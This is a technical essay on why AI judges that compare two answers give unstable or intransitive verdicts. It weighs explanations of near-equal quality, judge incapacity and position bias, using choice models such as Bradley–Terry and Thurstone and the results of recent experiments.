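# Unstable Rankings from AI Judges: Error, Indifference or Intransitive Preference

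## How unstable verdicts arise and how choice models describe them

An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and gives a verdict on which answer is better. Developers use these judges because human raters are slower and more expensive, and because many prompts (draft a complaint letter, explain a theorem to a child) have no answer key. Developers use the verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to train other models.

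Both uses assume that the judge would repeat its verdict on a second call and that its verdicts on different pairs fit a single ranking. Both assumptions regularly fail. The two answers may be nearly equal, so it matters little which one wins. One answer may be better, but the judge can't detect it. Or there may be no single ranking behind the verdicts, in which case looking harder for one is a mistake. All three situations can produce exactly the same record of verdicts.

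### From verdicts to a reward model

A leaderboard usually compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model and ranks the models by their share of wins, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Training needs the individual verdicts instead. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a preference dataset as a list of triples, each holding a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The labels can come from people or from an AI judge. A reward model then learns to give any single answer a score r(x, y), and that score guides the training of another model. The reward model learns by minimising

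loss = −average of log logistic( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

If the dataset holds many verdicts on one pair and a share p of them favour A, the loss on that pair is smallest when r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)). The best gap is about 1 if A wins 73% of the verdicts and zero if A wins half. In practice, the dataset rarely reveals p. Judge pipelines typically make one call per item, as Yorke (2026) notes in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, so the label is a single draw, and a second call might have gone the other way.

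*RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges, which compare two answers directly, from scalar reward models, which score each answer and then compare the scores. A prompted judge can put A over B, B over C and C over A, but a scalar reward model cannot, because numerical scores always have an order.

### Flips and cycles

A judge can be unstable on one pair, or across several pairs, and either failing can occur without the other.

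The flip rate measures how unstable a judge is on one pair. It is the share of repeated calls that differ from the judge's most common verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave 29 pairs of answers to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, with 50 calls per pair. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, and about 28% of pairs had flip rates above 20%. One pair reached 56%, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie, so its most common verdict took just 44% of the calls. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, which makes this a stress test. The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so its flip rates combine the effect of order with random variation, which are better measured separately.

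Across pairs, a judge's verdicts can form a cycle in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles by having two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare answers from three models at a time. They averaged each preference over both orders of the answers, with two calls per order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences still broke transitivity on 4% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on how close the three models were, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%.

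A judge can consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its flip rate is zero, but its ranking depends on which answer is the baseline. With A as the baseline, the order is C, A, B, since C beats A and B loses to A. With B as the baseline, it is A, B, C, and with C, it is B, C, A. The ranking changes only because each baseline uses different pairs. A milder form appears in real leaderboards. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among whole models once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, but the ranking still shifted with the baseline.

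### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature zero the model takes the most probable token every time, but its verdicts can still flip.

Yorke ran the judge GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts at temperature zero, with a pinned model version, fixed answers and both orders of presentation. Across three identical runs on the same day, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between win, loss and tie. The overall score moved by only about a point because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The instability would therefore barely show on a leaderboard, but it would change about a fifth of the labels in a training set. A pilot in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was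 steadier, also at temperature zero. All ten calls agreed on 40 of the 50 prompts, and on the other ten prompts, roughly one in three pairs of calls disagreed. The hosting service is probably the cause, since, as Yagubyan points out, rounding and the batching of requests can alter the arithmetic slightly from call to call.

Verdicts can also change with the order of the two answers. In an order swap, the judge compares the same pair twice, with the positions exchanged the second time. The swap is called a reversal if the judge picks a different answer the second time. Rewording the instructions can change verdicts too. When Yagubyan rewrote the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

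Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, worked out how to apportion the blame. They crossed many wordings of the prompt with both orders and made several calls in each combination. Take two verdicts at random from the whole collection. The chance that they disagree splits exactly into four parts:

total = call + order + wording + interaction of wording with order.

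The call part is the chance that two calls disagree under identical conditions. On one panel of 50 items, it made up 76% of all disagreement for the open-weight model Qwen3.6 and 88% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest part. Inconsistent judges can therefore have different defects.

Their temperature experiment shows that reducing one source of instability can increase another. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance of disagreement between identical calls from 35% to under 1%, but the part due to wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

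The format of the reply also matters. In Yorke's experiment, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun in set-ups where GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in set-ups that asked for only a label. This greater stability does not by itself show that bare labels are better. Under otherwise default instructions, the bare-label judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the reasoning judge, and the two judges' outcomes differed on 41.6% of prompts. The bare-label instructions also dropped the request to check for errors, so these differences cannot be attributed to the format alone.

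### Scores with noise

This suggests describing a judge by its choice probability, the probability that it picks A over B under stated conditions. Repeated calls give a rough estimate. If A wins 50 of 100 independent calls, the standard error is 5 percentage points. For open-weight models, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, avoid sampling by reading the probabilities of the two possible reply tokens directly from the model.

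The classic models of choice probability come from psychology and chess. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that one observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone supposed that each item, a sample of handwriting for instance, produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions are normally distributed and independent, with means μ and standard deviations s, then

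P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all the spreads are equal and only the gap between the two means matters.

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = logistic(λ_A − λ_B), with λ = log π.

Here π is a positive number measuring each answer's strength, and λ is that answer's score. The reward-model loss above uses this formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice it usually fits data about as well as Thurstone's model.

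Under the Bradley–Terry model, cycles can occur by chance, but the two directions round a cycle must be equally likely: the probability of A over B, B over C and C over A must equal the probability of the three reverse verdicts. If three answers are equally good and each pair is judged once, each direction has a probability of one eighth, so a quarter of such triples form a cycle even though the verdicts come from a consistent set of scores. A single observed cycle is therefore weak evidence of any particular cause.

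For language models, part of this theory holds by construction. A model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that drawing a token from these probabilities is mathematically identical to adding random noise to each logit and taking the largest, where the temperature sets the scale of the noise. If the reply must be one of two labels, the probability of the first is logistic((u₁ − u₂) / τ), where u₁ and u₂ are their logits and τ is the temperature.

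Judges need not obey Bradley–Terry. Each logit depends on the whole prompt, including the rival answer, so the logit gaps for different pairs do not have to come from one score per answer. A judge can therefore follow the logistic formula exactly on every pair and still have a cycle. Each logit is also for a label attached to a position, so the gap can depend on which answer is shown first. Let d be the part of the gap due to the answers and b a bonus for being shown first, both measured in units of the temperature. The judge then picks A with probability logistic(d + b) when A comes first and logistic(d − b) when it comes second. If d is zero, the probability of picking A averages exactly one half over the two orders, however large b is.

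### A fixed score or a ranking redrawn at each call

Suppose a judge picks A over B in 70% of calls. In a Bradley–Terry model, A has a fixed lead of about 0.85 in log-odds, and noise sometimes outweighs it. But the judge might instead use one standard, which favors A, in 70% of its calls and another, which favors B, in the other 30%, without making an error under either.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study of human choice, state the contrast clearly. In one family of models the preference is fixed and the responses are noisy, with an error rate below one half. In the other, the preference itself varies and the response follows it without error. The second family gives

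P(A beats B) = sum of the probabilities of all rankings that place A above B.

This is a mixture of rankings. Every verdict comes from a consistent ranking, but the ranking changes between calls.

A fixed ranking with noisy responses and a mixture of rankings are indistinguishable on a single pair, because any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits both some score gap and some mixture. Even with more pairs, telling them apart takes a lot of data. Brown and colleagues reanalysed 30 people who had each made 200 choices among five gambles. A fixed ranking with noisy responses was the best fit for eight people, and a mixture of rankings was the best fit for six. Seven fell under models that allow intransitive preferences, whereas the index used in the original study had classified 18 as intransitive. The reanalysis could not classify the other nine.

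The word "noise" is similarly ambiguous. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that economists interpret the random term in these models as faulty perception of the options, passing changes of taste, or differences between people within a group. Thurstone declined to say what the fluctuating process was, since his law did not depend on it. That generality makes it easier to fit data but does not help explain why a particular judge's verdicts vary. Seeing the judge's logits does not fully resolve the ambiguity either. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, the logits at the verdict depend on the reasoning it happened to produce. It may focus on a factual error in one call and on needless length in the next. The final token may then involve almost no chance, even though the criterion behind it has changed. Such a judge would behave much more like a mixture of rankings than like a score with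 noise.

### Indifference, incomparability and incapacity

Choice models describe how often a judge picks A, but not why. When the choice probability is near one half, the possible explanations need precise names.

Indifference means that the judge values the two answers equally, so a slight improvement to either would decide the choice. For example, if two letters of complaint make the same points equally well, correcting a spelling mistake in one makes it the better letter.

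Two answers are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equal. For example, one explanation of photosynthesis may be thorough but dry, and another vivid but missing a step. Correcting a spelling mistake in the vivid one improves it but does not make it better than the thorough one, as it would if the two had been equal. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) draws a related distinction between indifference, which counts as a definite preference relation, and "preferential gaps", where an agent has not settled how two outcomes compare.

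Incapacity means that one answer is better by the given standard, but the judge cannot detect the difference. For example, two proofs may look alike, but one contains a false step that the judge misses. Unlike the other two terms, incapacity presupposes a standard outside the judge, so it cannot be diagnosed without one.

Most judging prompts don't let a model express these distinctions. Thurstone's law applies when "no 'equal' judgments are allowed", and Mazeika and colleagues told their models to reply with only "A" or "B". Some prompts allow ties, and some choice models include them, but a tie does not reveal which of the three conditions produced it. Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question in both orders and pooled the counts before fitting Thurstone's model. Pooling cancels a simple bonus for position when the options are equal, but it would also make a model that always picked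 the first option look indifferent.

Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Song and colleagues stress that without it, no function can assign each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. For a judge that sometimes reverses its verdicts, transitivity has to be defined in terms of choice probabilities, and there are several versions of different strengths. The weakest, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that the majority verdicts contain no cycle.

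### Five invented judges

In a hypothetical example that distinguishes these possibilities, five judges each compare answers A and B in 100 calls, 50 with A shown first and 50 with B shown first.

| Judge | How it reaches its verdict | Picks of A when A is first | Picks of A when A is second | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | A and B are equal, and it guesses | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
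| First-slot | It picks whichever answer comes first | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Incapable | A is better, but it misses this and guesses | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Two-criteria | It draws accuracy or brevity at random; A is more accurate, B is shorter | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Cyclic | It applies one fixed rule, which puts A over B, B over C and C over A | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0% |

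A simple rule can produce the cyclic judge's choices. Suppose the judge picks the more accurate answer unless the accuracy ratings differ by less than two points, when it picks the shorter one. A, B and C have accuracy ratings of 6, 7 and 8, and A is the shortest and C the longest. A beats B on length and B beats C on length, but C beats A on accuracy. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, one of the models that Brown and colleagues fitted to their human subjects' choices.

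The flip rate is 50% for every judge except the cyclic one. Separating the calls by order identifies the first-slot judge, because the decomposition of Feng and colleagues attributes all its variation to order. The indifferent, incapable and two-criteria judges still look identical, because all their variation is between calls that use the same order. More verdicts on A and B under the same instructions will not distinguish them. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) similarly points out that a person who picks among all the options with equal probability may be making only mistakes, or may be perfectly rational and indifferent.

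The reward-model loss doesn't distinguish these judges either. For each of the four judges that split evenly, the loss is smallest when A and B receive the same score. For the cyclic judge, if the dataset contains equally many verdicts on all three pairs, the best scores for A, B and C are also equal, even though the judge always gives the same verdict on any given pair.

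## The view that unstable verdicts mark answers of nearly equal quality

The most charitable explanation of an unstable judge is that the answers it compares are almost equally good. A judge that picks A in one call and B in the next has then made no serious mistake either time. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make the fullest case for this view. They accept that judges contradict themselves, but object that researchers count every contradiction equally and so steer developers away from judges that would rank answers well. They point out that human annotators also disagree most about pairs that are close in quality.

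### What a flipped verdict costs under Bradley–Terry

Write Δ for the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores, so that A beats B with probability logistic(Δ). The log-likelihood of a verdict is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand. A verdict for A has log-likelihood log logistic(Δ), and a verdict for B has log logistic(−Δ). Since logistic(Δ) / logistic(−Δ) = e^Δ,

log logistic(Δ) − log logistic(−Δ) = Δ.

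Changing one verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood by exactly the size of the gap. Two invented pairs show how much this varies.

| | Close pair, Δ = 0.1 | Distant pair, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A wins | 52.5% | 95.3% |
| Log-likelihood of a verdict for A | −0.644 | −0.049 |
| Log-likelihood of a verdict for B | −0.744 | −3.049 |
| Cost of a flip from A to B | 0.1 | 3 |
| Chance that two independent calls disagree | 49.9% | 9.0% |

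A verdict for A is only 1.1 times as probable as a verdict for B on the close pair, but 20 times as probable on the distant pair. Brocai and Becker conclude that a flip is expected noise on a close pair and strong evidence of error on a distant one.

Even a perfect Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse answer about once in 21 calls when the gap is 3, so a few flips between distant answers in a large dataset prove little unless such pairs flip more often than the gap predicts. The gap must also be in the right units, because Δ measures quality relative to the rater's own noise. Two answers that are 3 apart for a steady rater may be only 1 apart for an erratic one.

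### Equal agreement, unequal rankings

If close pairs produce most of the flips, they also dominate any measure that weights all pairs equally, such as the share of reversals or the rate of agreement with people. Brocai and Becker tested such a measure in a simulation. They gave the items normally distributed scores, drew "human" verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model, and built judges that each matched exactly 60% of those verdicts, differing only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more the disagreements fell on pairs with widely separated scores, the less the judge's ranking matched the true one.

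A smaller invented case shows why. Take four answers, numbered 1 to 4 from best to worst, and a judge that compares all six pairs and gets three wrong. If the three errors fall on neighbours (1–2, 2–3 and 3–4), answers 1 and 2 finish with two wins each and answers 3 and 4 with one each, so the better half still ranks higher. If the three errors fall on the wider pairs (1–3, 1–4 and 2–4), answers 3 and 4 finish with two wins each and answers 1 and 2 with one each, so the worse half ranks higher. The harm comes from several wide errors together, since a single error on 1–4 only creates ties in the ranking, while a single error on 1–2 puts those two in the wrong order.

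Brocai and Becker also varied the simulation. Where the judge's errors fell mattered more when scores were spread uniformly, which leaves fewer close pairs. It mattered less when overall agreement was higher, because every judge then came near the best possible ranking, and when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with the human verdict. The random-choice variant most resembles an unstable judge, so the main simulation probably overstates the effect for judges whose only fault is instability.

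### Six judges on school texts and essays

To test real judges, Brocai and Becker used two collections of texts that people had already rated. CLEAR contains English reading passages for schools, which teachers compared in pairs for ease of understanding. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays, which graders scored from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each collection and showed six fairly small AI judges every pair in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same text both times. The table shows consistency for the quarter of pairs closest in human rating and for the quarter furthest apart, followed by the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one (1 means the same order).

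| Judge | CLEAR: closest | CLEAR: most distant | CLEAR: rank correlation | ASAP: closest | ASAP: most distant | ASAP: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
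| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

Every judge was more consistent on distant pairs, but overall consistency was a poor predictor of ranking quality. On CLEAR, the two GPT judges had almost the same overall consistency (78% and 80%), but GPT-5.4-mini produced a significantly better ranking. Gemma-3-4B was only 22% consistent overall, yet its ranking was not significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano's.

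Brocai and Becker then tested which measures predicted the rank correlation across the 12 combinations of judge and collection. Consistency on distant pairs predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.897. The correlation was 0.559 for overall consistency, 0.245 for consistency on close pairs, and −0.608 for the share of intransitive triads. Only the correlation for distant pairs was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

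This evidence is thin because the 12 points are six judges counted twice, and with so few points a correlation of 0.559 or −0.608 could easily be real and still miss significance. Brocai and Becker concede the limited statistical power, but they argue that a measure this noisy is no use for choosing a judge anyway. Distant-pair consistency also has an advantage over the other consistency measures, because the human ratings that select the distant pairs also score the final ranking. The result may apply less to stronger judges. Brocai and Becker chose small models partly because larger ones approach the ceiling on these texts, and they expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

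### Ties behind intransitive verdicts

The same view offers an explanation for many verdicts that seem to fit no ranking. If a judge reverses itself on a pair, the two verdicts cancel out, and researchers commonly record a tie. Brocai and Becker sorted the intransitive triads that result into three kinds:

- **Cyclic:** The three verdicts form a cycle.
- **Mixed:** A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie.
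- **Inequality:** A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

The rate of cyclic triads was 0.0% for every judge on both collections. Mixed triads never exceeded 4.9%, while inequality triads ranged from 3.6% to 29.3%. However, Xu and colleagues found cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

An inequality triad is compatible with a single ranking. Suppose a judge can only separate answers that differ by more than one point, and A, B and C are worth 8, 7.2 and 6.4. The judge ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C because they differ by 1.6 points. Across the 12 combinations, the share of intransitive triads was strongly correlated with the share of reversals (0.928), so Brocai and Becker regard the triad share as largely a second measure of the same indecision.

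*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) traced most transitivity violations to ties. These "inequality violations" made up 84.6% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. The rest need not be true cycles, because the paper's "circular" category covers any case in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, including when A and C tie.

However, the baseline method records a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. Even a judge that always confidently picked whichever answer came first would get a tie on every pair, so a tie does not show that the judge considered the answers equal.

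Instead of comparing two final verdicts, Wang and colleagues add up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and choose the outcome with the highest total. This reduced the share of four-answer sets containing a violation from 20.3% to 3.8% for the 8B judge, and from 7.2% to 1.9% for the 70B judge. Part of the drop is automatic, since an inequality violation requires two ties and this method leaves fewer of them. But breaking ties at random would have created many new cycles, whereas violations of every kind became rare. Exact agreement with human-checked labels also rose, by between 1.2 and 6.9 percentage points across four judges. So on at least some "tied" pairs, the probabilities favoured the better answer. That is equally consistent with answers that are nearly but not quite equal and with a judge that detects a difference but lets position override it.

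### Re-runs of near-tied comparisons

The evidence on plain re-runs comes from *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Its full study had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Over ten identical runs, the verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the 5,000 comparisons. On the comparisons where it changed, pairs of runs disagreed 39.6% of the time.

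If the changes were rare slips on clear cases, most unstable comparisons would have split 9–1, but only 26% did. About half split 7–3 or closer, which suggests that the judge's choice probability was near 50%.

The rankings were much as Brocai and Becker would expect. Gemini put the same five models in its top five in all ten runs, but Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B, which were nearly tied lower down, swapped places in four. Their AlpacaEval win rates against the baseline were 39.6% and 39.3%. But two models can be nearly tied overall even if their individual answers differ widely in quality. One might write much better code and the other much better poems, with the differences cancelling out in the average.

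### Measuring closeness without the judge

The view looks strong so far, but some of its support is circular. *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses unstable verdicts as a proxy for nearly equal quality, though it notes that an ambiguous prompt or random variation in the judge's reasoning could also make verdicts unstable. If unstable verdicts define which pairs are close, then the claim that judges are unstable on close pairs is true whatever the quality of the answers.

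A subtler version of the problem affects the best-known evidence on position. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that consistency under an order swap rises with the quality gap, though with many exceptions. They took the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts. Let w be the share of pairs on which the judge picks a given model's answer in both orders, and l the share on which it picks the rival's answer in both. Shi and colleagues count everything else, including reversals, as half a win. This gives

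win rate = w + (1 − w − l) / 2, and quality gap = |win rate − 1/2| = |w − l| / 2.

Consistency is at least w + l, which is never smaller than |w − l|, so consistency is always at least twice the quality gap. A gap of 0.4 guarantees consistency of at least 80%, however the judge works. A judge that always picks the first answer gives every pair of models a gap of zero, even if one model is far better. At a gap of zero, consistency could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the low values that Shi and colleagues observed there are a real finding and not just a result of the arithmetic. But their curve cannot show that reversals are related to the quality of the answers.

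Testing this view requires a measure of closeness that doesn't come from the judges. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) used human reviewers' scores for research papers. Verdicts were more consistent after two papers swapped positions when their review scores were further apart, and the effect was statistically significant but weak. The pattern is much clearer in Brocai and Becker's experiment, which also used ratings independent of the judges. Similarity of wording is a poor substitute for either measure, since *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs whose verdicts reversed were barely more similar than pairs whose verdicts stayed the same.

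Judges do seem to reverse themselves more often on close pairs, but a developer who sees a reversal usually needs to know how likely it is that the answers are close. Brocai and Becker's figures allow a rough estimate. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-mini reversed itself on 20% of all pairs, 34% of the closest quarter and 4% of the most distant quarter. The closest quarter therefore supplied about 0.25 × 0.34 / 0.20 = 43% of its reversals, the most distant quarter 5%, and the middle half the rest. For GPT-5.4-nano, the closest quarter supplied only 32% and the most distant 11%. Since any pair has a 25% chance of being in the closest quarter, a reversal makes closeness more likely but is far from establishing it.

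### Close for people, but not for the judge

A judge may prefer one of two answers that people consider equal. In ASAP 2.0, the graders gave both essays the same score in 28% of pairs. On those pairs, five of the six judges still picked the same essay in both orders 62% to 78% of the time.

A judge that saw no difference between two answers would pick the same one in both orders at most half the time. Two independent coin tosses agree half the time, and any preference for one position makes agreement rarer. So if a share s of the pairs look equal to the judge, its consistency can be at most 1 − s/2. A consistency of 78% on pairs that human graders rated equal means that at most 44% of those pairs looked equal to the judge, and a consistency of 62% means at most 76%. Equal human ratings therefore do not show that the judge was indifferent. The judges may have noticed real differences that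 a six-point scale is too coarse to record, or they may have favoured something that the graders rightly ignored, such as length.

Gemma-3-4B poses the opposite problem for the view. Its consistency of 9% on the closest CLEAR pairs is far below the 50% that coin tosses would give, and when it reversed itself, it almost always picked the first text both times. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for position, so it cannot produce consistency below 50%. The view might be repaired by adding that position decides the verdict whenever the quality gap is too small to outweigh it. If d is the quality gap in the judge's assessment and b is the bonus for being shown first, a judge with no randomness reverses itself exactly when d is smaller in absolute value than b.

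That repair changes the argument significantly. Brocai and Becker ran the four open-weight judges (both Ministral and both Gemma models) with deterministic settings, so repeating a question would have produced the same verdict, and those judges' reversals cannot come from the call-to-call noise that the derivation describes. The experiment supports the claim that an answer's position can decide the verdict when the answers are close in quality, but it leaves the claim about noisy repeated calls largely untested.

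Shi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in essentially 100% of repeated calls, even at temperature 1, but was only 76% consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. They conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. Repeating calls in the same order would average out the noise in Brocai and Becker's derivation, but not this bias.

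### Instability that closeness does not explain

Reversals on distant pairs are the hardest to reconcile with this view. Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdict on about half of the most distant pairs, and the other judges did so on 3% to 16%. Brocai and Becker attribute these cases to "genuine conceptual misalignment", meaning that the judge treats some pairs as close that people rank far apart. This may well be right, but it departs from the view that the answers are nearly equal. One answer is clearly better by the human standard, and the judge either cannot detect this or applies a different standard.

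Errors in the human ratings may explain why some of these pairs are rated so far apart, but they cannot explain why judges differ so much on the same material. On the most distant ASAP pairs, Ministral-3-3B reversed its verdict 6% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 16% and Gemma-3-4B 47%. The spread is proportionally wider in the re-runs reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.16%, roughly 40 times as many, although both judges received identical answers in the same order.

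A defender of the view can reply that closeness in quality determines which pairs of answers are at risk of flipping, while the judge's noise and bias determine how many do. This seems to be the most defensible version of the view. It means that a developer cannot infer the size of a quality gap from a flip rate without knowing how noisy and biased the judge is.

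## The view that unstable verdicts mark a judge that cannot tell

In some pairs, one answer is indisputably better. If one solution to an algebra problem is right and the other is wrong, a judge that reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped has made a mistake in one of the two orders. According to the incapacity view, much of the instability in AI judges is of this kind. The judge fails to recognize the better answer, so its verdict depends on chance or on the order of the answers. This would explain the reversals on pairs where one answer is much better than the other, which closeness in quality could not explain.

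### Reversals on pairs with a reference answer

JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, contains pairs of answers with a reference label for the better one. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave 534 of these pairs, in both orders, to four small open-weight judges (three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B). The judges switched answers on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs when the order was reversed. When they chose the same answer both times, it matched the label 60% to 69% of the time. When they switched, their choice from the first order matched the label only 47% to 51% of the time.

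When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so these reversals were not random variation between calls.

Part of the drop in accuracy follows from what a reversed pair is, so the drop supports the incapacity view less strongly than it seems to. On a reversed pair, the judge picks the right answer in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy over both orders is 50%, however able it is. Accuracy in the first order alone could differ from 50%, but it will be close if the judge favours one position and the better answer appears there about half the time.

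The accuracy on stable pairs is more informative. Suppose a judge always picks the right answer on some pairs and picks at random in each order on the rest. Half of the random pairs will reverse, a quarter will be right both times, and a quarter will be wrong both times. Qwen3-4B reversed its verdict on 31.5% of pairs, so on this account it picked at random on 63% and always correctly on the other 37%. Its accuracy on stable pairs should then be (37 + 15.75) / 68.5, or 77%.

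None of the four judges exceeded 69%, so Qwen3-4B must have picked the wrong answer in both orders more often than it would have by guessing. If the judge chose by position on the pairs it didn't know, we would expect even fewer stable errors, and the discrepancy would be larger. The judge therefore consistently preferred the worse answer on some pairs, and a count of reversals misses those errors.

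### Predicting reversals from a judge's activations

Shaik and colleagues mainly wanted to predict a reversal without running the second comparison. Inside a language model, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Shaik and colleagues recorded this list, h, just before the judge wrote its first verdict, and trained a linear probe on it:

P(reversal) = logistic(w · h + c),

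where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. The probe saw nothing from the second order except, during training, whether the verdict had reversed.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen reversed pair a higher risk than a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On questions held out of training, the scores ranged from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. The probes scored 0.062 to 0.113 higher than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the verdict logits, the difference in answer length, and the judge's first choice.

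A probe might have predicted reversals just by detecting which answer the judge was about to pick. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, a verdict for the second answer was reached despite that bias and will rarely reverse. Shaik and colleagues therefore also compared only pairs with the same first verdict. Qwen3-8B's score fell to 0.785, but the probe's lead over the rival grew for every judge. Probes trained on JudgeBench also scored 0.685 to 0.853 on MT-Bench without adjustment, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned which JudgeBench topics produce unstable verdicts.

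The probes show that a judge's activations contain information correlated with reversals, but not what that information is about or whether the judge uses it. A probe would succeed if the activations reflected how close the answers were in quality, how hard the question was, or how strongly position affected that pair. Because the probes were trained to predict reversals rather than errors, they cannot distinguish a judge that is unable to tell which answer is better from one that is comparing nearly equal answers.

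A causal test would change the activations along the direction w and check whether reversals became rarer. Shaik and colleagues did not do this, and they present their results only as prediction. A different probe, trained on the reference labels, could test incapacity more directly. If it recovered the right answer on pairs where the verdict reversed, the judge would have detected the difference but not used it in its verdict. Shaik and colleagues cite work that recovered human preferences from judges' activations, so this is a real possibility.

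### Contradictory verdicts with high confidence

Another outside standard comes from search research, where human assessors graded passages in the TREC Deep Learning collections from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable. They then had four small open-weight judges choose between passages from different groups, showing each pair in both orders without allowing ties.

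The judges contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of all pairs. They did so even on nearly a third of the pairs in which humans had graded one passage as best and the other as unacceptable. Yu and colleagues conclude that the judges "fail to perceive the quality gap".

On about three quarters of the contradictory pairs, the judge gave its chosen label a probability above 0.95 in both orders, whereas a judge that cannot tell two passages apart would presumably give each a probability near one half. A developer who discarded low-confidence verdicts would therefore keep most of the contradictions. Shaik and colleagues similarly found that the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's verdict logits was almost useless for predicting reversals (an AUROC of 0.518).

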